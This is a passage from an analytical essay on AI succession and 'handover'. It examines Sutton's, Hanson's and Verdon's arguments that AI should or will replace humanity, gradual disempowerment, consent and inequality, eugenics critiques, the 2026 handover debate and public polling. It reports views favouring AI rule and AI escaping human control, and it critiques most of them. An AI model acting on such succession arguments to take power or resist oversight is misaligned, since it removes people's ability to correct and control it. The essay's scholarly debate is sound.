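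How much AIs inherit from us also depends on how developers build them. Richard Sutton predicts in *The future of AI*, a summary of one of his talks, that AI will stop relying on human data and learn from its own experience. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he praised AlphaZero, which mastered board games without using human knowledge and surpassed its predecessor. If future AI develops the same way, the most capable AIs may inherit the least from us. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz strongly disputes Sutton's low opinion of language models. These models learn from human writing, so Hanson's third step is more plausible if they lead to superintelligence.

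### What parents owe their children

Sutton compares AIs to children because he objects to controlling them. Slashdot quotes him asking whether a parent would want a button that turned off a child who did the wrong thing. He has also argued that treating powerful AIs as mere slaves would be unethical, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*

If AIs turn out to be conscious, he has a point, because their creators would owe them something. But parents can do without an off button because children grow up slowly, among people about as strong as they are, and courts can lock them up if they become violent. The comparison therefore supports giving AIs freedom within enforceable laws, but not giving them everything. Anyone worried about creating conscious slaves could also decide not to create conscious AIs.

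Patel objected that kinship isn't enough. Nazis were human, he said, and we would be alarmed at handing power to a generation of them. He suggested treating AIs as good parents treat children, by teaching them to be honest and to refuse to do harm but not planning their whole lives. Sutton doubted that there were universal values everyone could agree on, though he thought people should seek voluntary change.

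Sutton also said that we can choose whether to regard AIs as offspring and celebrate their achievements, or as outsiders and be horrified. This weakens the argument from descent, because if we can choose whether AIs are our children, we can't have a duty to step aside for them simply because they are our children.

Ordinary parents don't expect their children to displace everyone alive. A new generation takes over gradually as the old one retires, and most families have children in it. Superintelligent AIs made by a handful of companies might take over within a few years, displacing people who were mostly in the middle of their lives.

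Hanson replies that our biological descendants would also come to differ greatly from us. As the LessWrong post *2012 Robin Hanson comment on "Intelligence Explosion"* shows, he took a passage in which the researchers Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon warned that AIs would surpass us at everything and might destroy what we value, and replaced "AI" with "descendant". The warning still made sense, and he concluded that most of the details about AI were irrelevant to it. The game designer Frank Lantz, in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, finds this view of the problem extremely compelling.

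Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) shows how strange our descendants could be even if they began as particular people. Uploaded humans, or "ems", run an economy too fast for anyone with a biological brain to compete in. Employers copy the few most productive people over and over, and most of the copies are short-lived. The economist Bryan Caplan complained in Econlib (2016) that Hanson "only pretends to dodge philosophy of mind". Hanson's argument from descent requires an answer to whether ems would be conscious, because if they felt nothing, a world full of them would be a poor legacy however faithfully they copied us.

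I think Hanson is right that a change of values can be frightening without any AI. But a person who finds the world of ems appalling could worry about both futures instead of neither. A reader of the LessWrong post replied more directly that human generations differ in their values but rarely have both the power and the desire to exterminate their ancestors.

Joe Carlsmith reconstructs Hanson's argument in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?* In this reconstruction, people fear AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to commit mass murder, seize power and fill the future with worthless things. Hanson denies that AIs are more likely to do so, and concludes that the extra fear is prejudice. Carlsmith points out that the argument depends almost entirely on that denial. The denial is a factual claim about how AIs will behave, and calling them descendants does not support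 it.

The argument from descent would justify AI succession only if AIs inherited what we most want to pass on, and if parents had a duty not only to let their grown children be free but also to give up their own place in the world to them. AIs might one day inherit what matters most to us, but parents have no duty to give up their place even to human children.

### Sutton's four steps to succession

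A parent's duties would hardly matter if nobody could prevent succession. Sutton gave a talk on succession in 2023, and he gave Patel a four-step argument that it is inevitable.

1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level, so they will reach superintelligence.
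4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will inevitably gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that "succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable". A future run by augmented humans would fit this conclusion, so even if all four steps of his argument are true, they don't show that AI will replace us.

He described the steps as clear and sure to happen. But an argument can have a doubtful conclusion even if each step is likely. If each of the four steps had a 90 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four were true would be $0.9^4$, or about 66 percent. To be 99 percent sure of the conclusion, we would need to be about 99.75 percent sure of each step.

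AI's progress by 2026 has made the second and third steps more believable, though developers could reach superintelligence without understanding how intelligence works. The first step is true but proves less than Sutton needs, because governments can sometimes restrain a dangerous technology without a world government, as the United States and Russia did when they cut their nuclear arsenals after the Cold War. That precedent is only partly encouraging, since both countries had already built the weapons and kept thousands of them.

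The fourth step links intelligence with power, but the two don't always go together, since the cleverest people rarely run countries. Sutton could answer that the gap between two people is tiny compared with the gap between people and a superintelligence, and that we dominate chimpanzees because we are cleverer. That is a good reason to think a superintelligence *could* gain power, but whether it would depends on its goals and on what people let it control.

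Predictions like Sutton's can also affect whether they come true. Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, gives the standard example of a bank that fails because its customers expect it to fail and withdraw their money. In the same way, if enough politicians and engineers believe that nobody can prevent succession, nobody will try, and the belief will look correct.

### Losing influence without anyone choosing it

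Sutton's fourth step may not require AIs to seek power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humans could lose power even if no AI ever tried to take it.

The argument starts from the observation that economies, governments and cultures serve people tolerably well, partly because people steer them deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on people to function. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60 percent of the economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. If AI could do nearly every job better and more cheaply, these systems would no longer need people, and people could lose much of their influence over them.

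A simplified example shows why firms might bring this about without wanting to. Suppose 100 firms each pay their staff 10 units a year, and the staff spend it evenly across all 100 firms. If one firm replaces its staff with AI that costs almost nothing, it saves 10 units and loses only 0.1 in sales, because its former workers spent most of their pay at other firms. So every firm has a reason to do it. If they all do, each saves 10 and loses 10 in sales, so none gains anything and the workers have no income. The firms might then survive by selling to one another, or to AIs.

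Governments could go through something similar. Kulveit and colleagues compare this future to today's "rentier states", which are funded largely by income such as oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens' taxes. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to educate its people or listen to them. It might also need fewer human soldiers and police, who can refuse to fire on a crowd.

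Culture has had a crude safeguard too, since an ideology that destroyed its followers usually died out with them. AIs could keep such an ideology going without human followers.

Governments could respond by sharing out the wealth that AI creates, which would keep people fed but make them dependent on a government that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that attempts to fix one system often shift the burden onto another in this way.

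They distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people might be richer than ever while AIs made most decisions and used most of the economy's output. In absolute disempowerment, AIs would outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some could no longer afford to live. Humanity could die out as a result, even if each AI did what its owner had asked.

At an early stage, people may work with AI rather than lose their jobs to it. According to *Who's in Charge?* (2026), humans will probably first have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If people in these teams let the AI's values shape their work, and the teams win because they are faster, important work could drift away from human values even while people nominally still do it.

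Jedlička thinks such accounts leave out the people who would resist. He points to the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and to the Hollywood writers who demanded limits on AI in 2023. He also expects countries to take different paths because their institutions differ, with the European Union perhaps better able than the United States to cushion job losses. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of an invention opening a door that people can choose whether to walk through.

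He is probably right that the transition would not be smooth. But he grants that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and a strike works only while the employer needs the strikers. Resistance would therefore have to succeed before AI had removed most of the protesters' bargaining power. Different countries' choices might not last either, if the countries that kept people in charge fell behind the rest.

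*Gradual Disempowerment* describes a convincing mechanism but does not measure how far it has gone. The mechanism supports Sutton's fourth step better than his own appeal to intelligence does. However, Kulveit and colleagues do not think the outcome is certain. They say intervention is still possible, and suggest taxing AI revenue, requiring human oversight of critical decisions and limiting what AIs may own. They admit that the more such rules cost, the more companies and countries will want to evade them, and that nobody has a plausible plan for stopping the process altogether.

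### From prediction to approval

Kulveit and colleagues expect much the same outcome as Sutton, but consider it an existential catastrophe. Accepting the prediction therefore doesn't settle whether to welcome succession.

Sutton partly accepts this. He told Patel that succession could turn out well or badly, and that people should try to make the future good. But in his summary of *The future of AI*, he calls AI "the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" and says we should therefore embrace it with courage, pride and a sense of adventure. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* reports that he used almost the same words on stage, though he added that philosophy was only a hobby for him.

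Transhumanists should be especially suspicious of this step, because their movement began by rejecting it. Throughout history, people have considered ageing and death inevitable, and many wise people have advised accepting them gracefully. Transhumanists answered that being inevitable would not make death good, and that death might not be inevitable anyway.

Even an inevitable event can happen in better or worse ways. Every king dies, but kingdoms have fought civil wars over who should succeed him. If AI is bound to take over eventually, it still matters which AI does so, how soon, and what happens to the people alive at the time. Patel made a similar point using the example of Russia before the revolution. He said that someone unhappy with the tsar might want change, but should ask what kind before supporting it.

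Sutton had earlier said that humanity's record is poor and that most people already have little control over their governments. In reply to the point about Russia, he said it is "kind of aggressive" to insist that the whole future go our way. He is right that nobody should expect to control the distant future in detail. But the people who build a superintelligence would also shape everyone's future, so his warning applies at least as much to them as to those who want to stop them.

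If we were certain that resistance would fail, we would have a reason to stop resisting and prepare, but not a reason to help. To get from his four steps to approval of succession, Sutton needs to show that the successors would make the future better. If he can show that, inevitability adds nothing to the argument.

### The physics behind effective accelerationism

Some successionists think the missing reason can be found in the universe itself. Guillaume Verdon announced effective accelerationism, or e/acc, on Twitter in May 2022 under the name Beff Jezos, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, written under the same name, he set out what he called a physics-first basis for the movement.

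The notes rely on work by another physicist, Jeremy England, on "dissipative adaptation". When an outside source such as sunlight pushes energy through a collection of matter, the matter can arrange itself in ways that absorb the energy and give it off as heat. Free energy is the usable part of this energy, and entropy is roughly a measure of how far energy has spread out and become unusable.

Verdon sees life as matter that is good at capturing free energy, intelligence as a way of finding more of it, and capitalism as a larger intelligence made up of many people and companies. He concludes that the universe favours ever greater and smarter civilisations, and that we should follow "the will of the universe" by speeding up their growth. Vox quotes him calling e/acc a "meta-religion".

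The notes contrast this with transhumanism, which they call "awfully anthropocentric" when people treat it as the only moral path. Verdon predicts that we will one day see such views as we now see the belief that the Sun goes round the Earth. He thinks consciousness will have to move to non-biological hardware to reach the stars. He also says we need not worry about unconscious "zombie" successors, because conscious minds would outcompete them, but he gives no evidence for this.

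A LessWrong post, *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, checks these claims against England's physics. England began with a result that Gavin Crooks published in 1999. Suppose that particles in contact with their surroundings go from one exact arrangement, $A$, to another, $B$. Then

$$\frac{P(A \to B)}{P(\text{the same change in reverse})} = e^{\Delta S}$$

where $\Delta S$ is the entropy added to the surroundings, in units that make it a plain number. If $\Delta S$ is 10, the change is about 22,000 times likelier to happen than to run backwards. For a shot on a billiard table it is so large that nobody will ever see the balls rewind.

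England extended this result to compare two possible end states of a system, such as a dish of chemicals and a dish of algae. Four things affect which is likelier:

- how close each state is to thermal equilibrium, where nothing more would happen without an outside push;
- how easily the system could slip back to where it started;
- how much energy it dissipates on the way;
- how consistent that dissipation is across different routes.

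Verdon's argument rests on the fact that a state that dissipates more is more likely if everything else is equal, but everything else rarely is. The post accepts that England's derivation seems correct but argues that it can't support a forecast about the cosmos.

The theory applies to systems that receive energy from outside. The Earth does, but the universe as a whole does not, as far as anyone knows.

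Living things also don't dissipate much more energy than lifeless ones. A tree uses some of the sunlight that falls on it and eventually gives it all off as heat, but bare soil would have turned the same light into heat too. Mercury, which has no life, turns about as much sunlight into heat as the Earth does. It gets between 4.6 and 10.6 times as much sunlight per square metre, but its radius is 0.38 times as large, so its total is between $4.6 \times 0.38^2 \approx 0.7$ and $10.6 \times 0.38^2 \approx 1.5$ times the Earth's.

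If the universe favoured whatever produced the most entropy, it would favour black holes. The post compares feeding a mass of nutrients to bacteria with throwing it into a black hole. For any realistic black hole formed from a star, the bacteria could never produce as much entropy, however long they multiplied.

England has objected to a grand reading of his research. According to the Jewish Review of Books' *Torah and the Thermodynamics of Life*, he pointed out that the novelist Dan Brown, who put him in a thriller, had misunderstood what his work implied for religion.

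### From what happens to what we should do

Even if the physics did favour superintelligent machines, Verdon would still need to explain why we should help them. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume noticed that writers on morals often move from what *is* the case to what *ought* to be without explaining the step. A conclusion about what we should do needs at least one premise about what is good or right, and physics doesn't contain any.

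Verdon could add the premise that we ought to promote whatever the universe tends to produce, but we reject that rule in ordinary life. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* notes that nature also tended toward infant death, and we didn't follow it. A reader of Beff's notes imagined a doctor who could treat a woman's cancer but refuses because the universe wills that the nutrients in her body feed younger living things. No one would accept the doctor's reasoning, even if his facts about the nutrients were correct.

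The word "will" also obscures a dilemma. If the tendency is as inescapable as gravity, it doesn't need a movement to accelerate it. If people can resist it, they still need a reason not to, because the tendency's existence doesn't give them one.

Larry Page's version has a similar problem. A Wall Street Journal essay, quoted on Slashdot, summarizes his position as "let the best minds win" and compares the wider outlook to the maxim that might makes right. If "best" means most likely to win, the slogan is true of any contest and recommends nothing. To recommend something, it has to mean most valuable, and Page then needs some reason to expect the most valuable minds to win.

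Part of e/acc doesn't depend on cosmic purpose. The notes argue that free markets find good uses for a new technology better than central planners do, because nobody understands a complex society well enough to control it. They cite the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises faster when its members' fitness varies more. This is a reasonable argument for letting many people experiment. But "fitness" in Fisher's theorem means success in reproducing, which can differ from anything we value. Variety also helps only if the population survives its worst experiments, and humanity might not recover from one failed superintelligence the way a country can recover from many failed start-ups.

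A defender of Verdon could say that he values consciousness and the growth of civilisation for their own sake, and mentions physics only to show that they are achievable. That position is more respectable, and many transhumanists share those values. But it is then an argument about what makes the future good, and we can't work out from the second law of thermodynamics whether a civilisation of machines would be better than one that still had people in it.

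## Who may decide: consent, inequality and public opinion

Someone with a good argument that machines would make the future better still has to explain why she may act on it when other people disagree. Transhumanists can defend ordinary enhancement by appealing to morphological freedom, because each person decides about her own body, but that defense doesn't extend to a change that affects everyone.

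### Consent for one person and for a species

A woman considering an experimental brain implant can ask her surgeon about the risks, weigh them against what she hopes to gain, and say no. If the operation fails, she suffers most of the harm. A company that builds a superintelligence puts everybody at risk, including people who have never heard of it. The writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) notes in *Building an unpopular world* that Anthropic's head of alignment has put the chance of human extinction above 10 percent. With eight billion people alive, a 10 percent chance of extinction amounts to 800 million expected deaths.

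People would also disagree about whether such a risk was worth taking, even if they agreed on its size. Under Bostrom's simplest rule for the timing of superintelligence, someone with 40 years left who hopes for 1,000 could accept a risk of death of up to 96 percent. Someone with the same 40 years left who wants only ten more, for a total of 50, could accept at most

$$1 - \frac{40}{50} = 20\%$$

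At a risk of 50 percent, the gamble is well worth taking for one of them and a terrible choice for the other. If this were surgery, each could choose for herself, but the risk from a superintelligence also falls on people who don't want it.

Enhancement, too, can affect people who refuse it. If most surgeons took a drug that let them operate safely for twenty hours, hospitals might stop hiring those who didn't. But the surgeons who refused would still be alive and could vote for laws to protect themselves.

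Unanimous consent to a change in the whole species is unattainable. If 99.99 percent of people agreed, 800,000 would still object. Letting any one of them block the change would also be unfair to others. A dying woman of 85, for example, never agreed to a ban on the technology that might have saved her, so doing nothing also needs a justification.

Majority rule is more practical, and people accept it for taxes and wars, partly because a later majority can reverse the decision. But voters could not remove a superintelligence that had taken permanent control. It is also unclear who should vote. American companies build most of the leading models, but Americans make up only about 4 percent of the world's population.

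People might consent if they were wiser and better informed, but relying on this argument lets whoever describes those wiser people decide what they want. Future generations cannot consent to anything we do, and Habermas raised a similar worry about designed children.

Under a weaker but still useful standard, developers would proceed in reversible steps, each with broad public support, and leave those who refuse with a decent life and some means of defending it. Gradual enhancement could meet this standard, but an irreversible transfer of power to AI could not, however good the AI was.

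### Who could afford enhancement

Transhumanists often answer worries about inequality by pointing out that new technologies start expensive and become cheap. Whether that is reassuring depends on how fast the technology improves. Suppose that each year's version of an enhancement raises a capacity by a fraction $r$ over the last, and that poor people get each version $T$ years after rich people. The rich then stay ahead by a factor of

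$$(1+r)^T$$

If an enhancement reaches others 15 years after the rich and improves by 1 percent a year, the rich stay 16 percent ahead. At 10 percent a year they are about four times ahead, and at 50 percent more than 400 times. So falling prices would do little to prevent a huge gap if the enhancement improved as fast as software. This matters most for uploads and mergers with AI, which people hope would improve at that speed.

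Genetic enhancement is slower, but harder to catch up with. An adult can replace an old phone but can't have her parents go back and choose a different embryo. If one group of families selected embryos in every generation, married only one another and gained about 2.5 IQ points per generation, it would be about 10 points ahead after four generations. Marriages outside the group would narrow the gap.

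Equal access would solve some of these problems better than others. Some enhancements are valuable mainly because other people lack them. If every applicant for a job becomes cleverer by the same amount, still only one of them gets it. A stronger immune system helps a person whether or not her neighbours have one, and it helps them too, because she is less likely to infect them. Governments therefore have a good reason to pay for such enhancements, as they do for vaccines. Hughes's democratic transhumanism depends on governments being willing to do this.

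In a 2016 Pew Research Center survey of 4,726 American adults, 73 percent thought that brain chips for healthy people would increase inequality, because at first only the wealthy could get them.

### The eugenics charge

Some critics object to transhumanism's idea of a better human. In a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Torres argued that transhumanism belongs to a bundle of seven movements they call TESCREAL. The letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Modern cosmists hope to spread through space and merge with technology. Rationalists here are the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's essays on clear thinking. Effective altruists try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, and longtermists give great weight to the far future.

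In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, Gebru and Torres argue that the values leading so many companies to try to build artificial general intelligence have their roots in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. Eugenicists wanted to improve the population by controlling who had children. More than thirty American states passed laws for this purpose, and doctors sterilised over 60,000 people under them. Gebru and Torres call this the first wave. In a second wave, beginning late in the century, supporters looked to genetic technology and parents' choices. Gebru and Torres place transhumanism in the second wave and argue that racism, contempt for disabled people and other attitudes carried over from the first.

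Julian Huxley links transhumanism to eugenics. He became president of Britain's Eugenics Society in 1959, two years after he published *Transhumanism*. As head of UNESCO in 1946, he had written that a radical eugenic policy would be politically impossible for many years, but that the organisation should ensure experts examined the question carefully. In *We Europeans* (1935), he and the anthropologist A. C. Haddon attacked the racial theories that the Nazis relied on, but he still believed that experts could rank people by quality.

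The evidence from more recent figures is mixed. In 1996 Bostrom wrote to the Extropians' mailing list that black people were less intelligent than white people, and used a racial slur. He apologised in 2023, when the email resurfaced. His 2002 paper on existential risks listed "dysgenic" pressures, the possibility that less intelligent people would have more children. He thought, however, that other developments would make the issue irrelevant long before evolution had much effect. His *Transhumanist FAQ* condemned forced sterilisation and defended people's freedom to make their own reproductive choices.

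Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, extends the charge to AI. Torres argues that the old eugenicists wanted some groups within the species to dominate, whereas transhumanists want a new species to take over. Torres describes two kinds of "digital eugenics", in which people either become digital by uploading themselves or build separate AIs to replace us. The article begins with an interviewer asking the investor Peter Thiel whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel hesitated for a long time before saying yes. He also said he would rather keep his body than become a computer program, so Torres does not count him as a digital eugenicist.

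James Hughes and Eli Sennesh replied in 2023 with *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*, after Gebru and Torres had begun presenting the idea in public. They argued that the acronym groups opponents together as if they were allies and leaves out the left-wing futurist tradition that Hughes and Sennesh belong to. Some of the people it groups together disagree strongly. Yudkowsky wants to ban the technology that Verdon's accelerationists want to build as fast as possible, and Hughes disagrees with the libertarian Extropians about what governments are for.

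Defenders also say that sharing an origin with eugenics does not make a position wrong. Many socialists, liberals and feminists of the early twentieth century supported eugenics, and few people think this discredits the welfare state or birth control. The link is also weak in Huxley's case, because More's circle seems to have coined the word "transhumanism" without knowing of him.

Gebru and Torres are right that the seven movements overlap, since their members have shared mailing lists, donors and employers. Their overlap helps explain how ideas about superintelligence reached AI companies, but it does not show that everyone in the movements holds the same values.

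The comparison with eugenics is more useful when applied to particular proposals. Eugenicists ranked people by worth, relied on bad science and used force. Transhumanists who insist on free choice reject the force, but a society where parents could buy intelligence might still come to see less clever people as mistakes. A successionist who would let superior machines kill inferior humans accepts both the ranking and the force. Shiller rejects force but wants better-off beings to replace worse-off ones, so the comparison partly applies to him.

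In the 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres also make an argument that doesn't depend on the history of eugenics. Engineers can test a system built for a specific job against what the job requires. Gebru and Torres argue that no one can do this for a system meant to do everything, and they recommend building AI for defined tasks.

### Catholic teaching and Vallor's humanism

Other critics start from a view of what makes human life valuable. The Catholic Church objected to transhumanist projects before Pope Leo XIV's 2026 encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* ("magnificent humanity"). In *Communion and Stewardship* (2004), a Vatican theological commission taught that people are stewards of their biological nature and may not dispose of it as they please. The commission accepted healing the body but called using genetics to make a superhuman being "unthinkable", because people cannot manufacture a human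 soul. *Dignitas Personae*, a Vatican instruction of 2008, warned that in trying to create a new type of human being, "man tries to take the place of his Creator".

In January 2025 the Vatican applied similar reasoning to AI in a note called *Antiqua et Nova*. It describes AI as a product of human intelligence rather than an artificial form of it. The note also warns against treating AI as a substitute for God, arguing that people who did so would really be worshipping humanity and would become slaves to their own work.

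Someone who doesn't believe in a creator has no reason to accept the argument about the soul, but can still accept the idea of stewardship. A trustee may not gamble with a child's money, even at good odds, because it belongs to the child. If people living now hold the human future in trust, they may not stake it on an experiment merely because they like the odds. Some religious people, such as the Mormon transhumanists, support transhumanism.

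In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor (2024) defends humanity on secular grounds. At a conference in 2023, she asked the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio how a machine without empathy, moral intelligence or conscious self-reflection could become "superhuman" just by solving problems faster. She thinks the word encourages people to see themselves as slow calculators and value their own agency less. If being human means performing tasks efficiently, a machine that performs them better looks like an improved human.

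Vallor does not think human nature is fixed. In *The AI Mirror* (2024), she draws on the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset's idea of "autofabrication", or self-making, which holds that humans, unlike other animals, have to decide what to become. She worries that AI trained on records of our past will keep reflecting old patterns and make it harder for us to become anything new. Transhumanists also want people to remake themselves. For Vallor, the people concerned have to do the remaking, and a machine that chose our future would take that task away from us even if it chose well.

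She writes in her essay that AI systems feel nothing and compares them to a tool that is "dark inside". She is more certain of this than the evidence allows. But her objection to the word "superhuman" would hold even if some machines were conscious, because a being can outperform people at every task without having a better life.

### The dispute over handing power to benevolent AI

In October and November 2026, people in and around the AI industry argued over whether humans should live on under the rule of a benevolent AI. Scott Alexander defended the idea in his October essay *Against Against Handover*. According to Parekh's summary in *AI* (2026), Alexander distinguished successionists, who want AI to rule even at the expense of human interests, from "handoverists". Handoverists put human interests first, but think that aligned AIs (AIs whose goals reliably match what is good for people)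 might serve those interests best by ruling. Alexander found the handoverist view plausible, and said that almost everyone in AI safety opposes successionism.

He described five versions, including "President Claude" and "Parliament of Angels". In the most extreme, called "God", people build a godlike AI, satisfy themselves it is fully aligned, and ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". The argument is that a wiser and kinder ruler would make fewer mistakes than we do, so overruling it would usually make people worse off. By Alexander's definition this is not successionism, because its purpose is human welfare. But AI would still become the leading form of intelligence, and people would live in comfortable retirement, as in the mildest versions of the succession view.

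In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) objected that it is hard to see what democracy would mean in such a world, or when most of humanity would have agreed to it. She also doubted that anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent. A developer at a leading AI company had told her that permanent disempowerment was not his preferred outcome, but that he could see no other and it was much better than everyone dying. He is right if those are the only two possibilities, but people who would rather not build superintelligence at all are entitled to ask why there are no others.

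Teslo calls the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* the most concrete account of a handover. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) presented the plan in July as a recommendation, not a prediction. They suppose that superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030 and that the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. All AI research would also become public, and dozens of companies would catch up with the leaders. The delay would give people ten more years to test AI and argue about what they want from it, which makes the plan much easier to defend than a handover by whichever company finishes first. But the two governments represent only about a fifth of the world's people.

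Teslo estimated that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community outside AI companies supports some kind of handover to AI, and that the share is higher among people in central roles at those companies. Others soon repeated the figure, but it is a rough impression from conversations during her first three weeks in San Francisco. It may also group people who would let AIs run the courts with people who would let one AI run everything.

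Several leading figures rejected the idea. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Jan Leike of Anthropic denied there was a silent consensus for it. He also reports that Boaz Barak of OpenAI wants humans to keep control by using AI to monitor other AI. Barak's plan requires trustworthy AIs to stay ahead of untrustworthy ones, and he accepts that developers are not on course to achieve this.

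Dario Amodei also denied that he or Anthropic supports a handover. Mowshowitz finds this consistent with Amodei's other public statements. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it reasonable to infer the opposite from Amodei's writing and from more explicit remarks by other Anthropic leaders. Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, mentions a 2023 Anthropic slide that envisioned "utopia ruled by God in a box". Mowshowitz doubts that the company fully approved the slide. Neither the slide nor the denial is strong evidence of Anthropic's current plans, because the slide is three years old and Amodei made the denial while his company was under public attack.

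Mowshowitz's own criticism is that people who reject a handover have no stable alternative. Except for not building superintelligence, every other plan he knows of seems to him worse or likely to collapse. One reason, given by an OpenAI employee who writes as "roon", is that organisations keep succeeding by handing more of themselves over to machines, whatever goals they started with. This is close to the mechanism of gradual disempowerment, and it means a company could sincerely oppose a handover and still bring one about.

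Some of the argument is about when delegating decisions to AI becomes giving up power. Mowshowitz points out that people already leave decisions to AI whenever they let it write software. Delegated power can be taken back, as when a company's owner can dismiss her manager. Alexander's "God" version would be more like signing away the company if people could not reverse it. A reversible version would be easier to justify, but people would have to keep the ability to run things themselves, and that ability fades without practice. Zhou describes a friend who had an AI optimise a run through the video game *Pokémon Blue* and had a world record within a couple of days, though he had never attempted such a run before.

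### What the public thinks

Most of the polls come from the United States, where majorities are wary of enhancement for healthy people. In Pew's 2016 survey, 69 percent were very or somewhat worried about brain chips that would greatly improve concentration and information processing, and 66 percent would not want one. In November 2021 Pew asked 10,260 adults whether widespread use of such chips would be good or bad for society. Bad was the answer of 56 percent and good of 13 percent, and the rest were mostly unsure. Opinion was evenly split, at 30 percent each way, on editing babies' genes to reduce their risk of serious disease. People seem to care about the difference between therapy and enhancement, even though philosophers have trouble defining it.

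Less is known about uploading. Michael Laakasuo and colleagues ran four studies in 2018 with 952 participants, who judged a story about a scientist transferring his mind to a computer. People who knew more science fiction tended to approve, and people who were more easily disgusted by sexual matters tended to condemn it. The studies help explain who objects, but their samples were not representative, so they can't show how many people in a country would object.

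Opinion on AI is easier to measure. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 38 percent of American adults were very concerned, and 35 percent somewhat concerned, that future AI systems could threaten human survival. When asked which worried them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents. Only 24 percent had a lot of trust, or some, in the leaders of AI companies. This matters if those leaders will decide when an AI is good enough to be put in charge. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that half the voters in another poll thought AI was moving too fast.

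The firm Blue Rose Research came closest to asking about a handover. It surveyed slightly more than 2,000 Americans, chosen to represent the adult population, about futures that AI companies describe as successes. Teslo reports these results:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Oppose legal rights for AI | 72% |
| Want humans to make all major decisions | 68% |
| View an AI-run future negatively | 67% |
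| Oppose a world without work | 65% |
| Reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% |
| Would push a button to stop AI from advancing | 58% |
| Want no superintelligent AI agents to exist | 45% |

These answers suggest that the public would not welcome a benevolent AI ruler. The wording of the question also seems to matter, since 67 percent disliked an AI-run future but only 59 percent rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI. Some of the other 41 percent may have been unsure rather than in favor.

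The same problem affects questions about slowing down. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five differently worded national polls in which between 55 and 77 percent said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, Americans want to slow development but not stop it, which is hard to reconcile with the 58 percent who would push Blue Rose's button. Perhaps a button makes stopping sound easy and without consequences. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, a narrower target than AI in general.

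The polls count against anyone who claims to be acting with the public's consent. They do not refute Alexander or Shiller, because a majority can be wrong about what would make a good future.

These results don't show whether people think it would be acceptable for AI to replace humanity if the AI were conscious and had better lives, which is the question that divides successionists from their opponents. Questions about concern for human survival don't quite measure this, because a person can think extinction likely without having considered whether any successor could make up for it. To measure views on succession, pollsters would have to ask separately about a world where AI rules and people live well, one where people freely stop having children, and one where AI kills them. They would also have to ask people in other countries, who would live in the same future.
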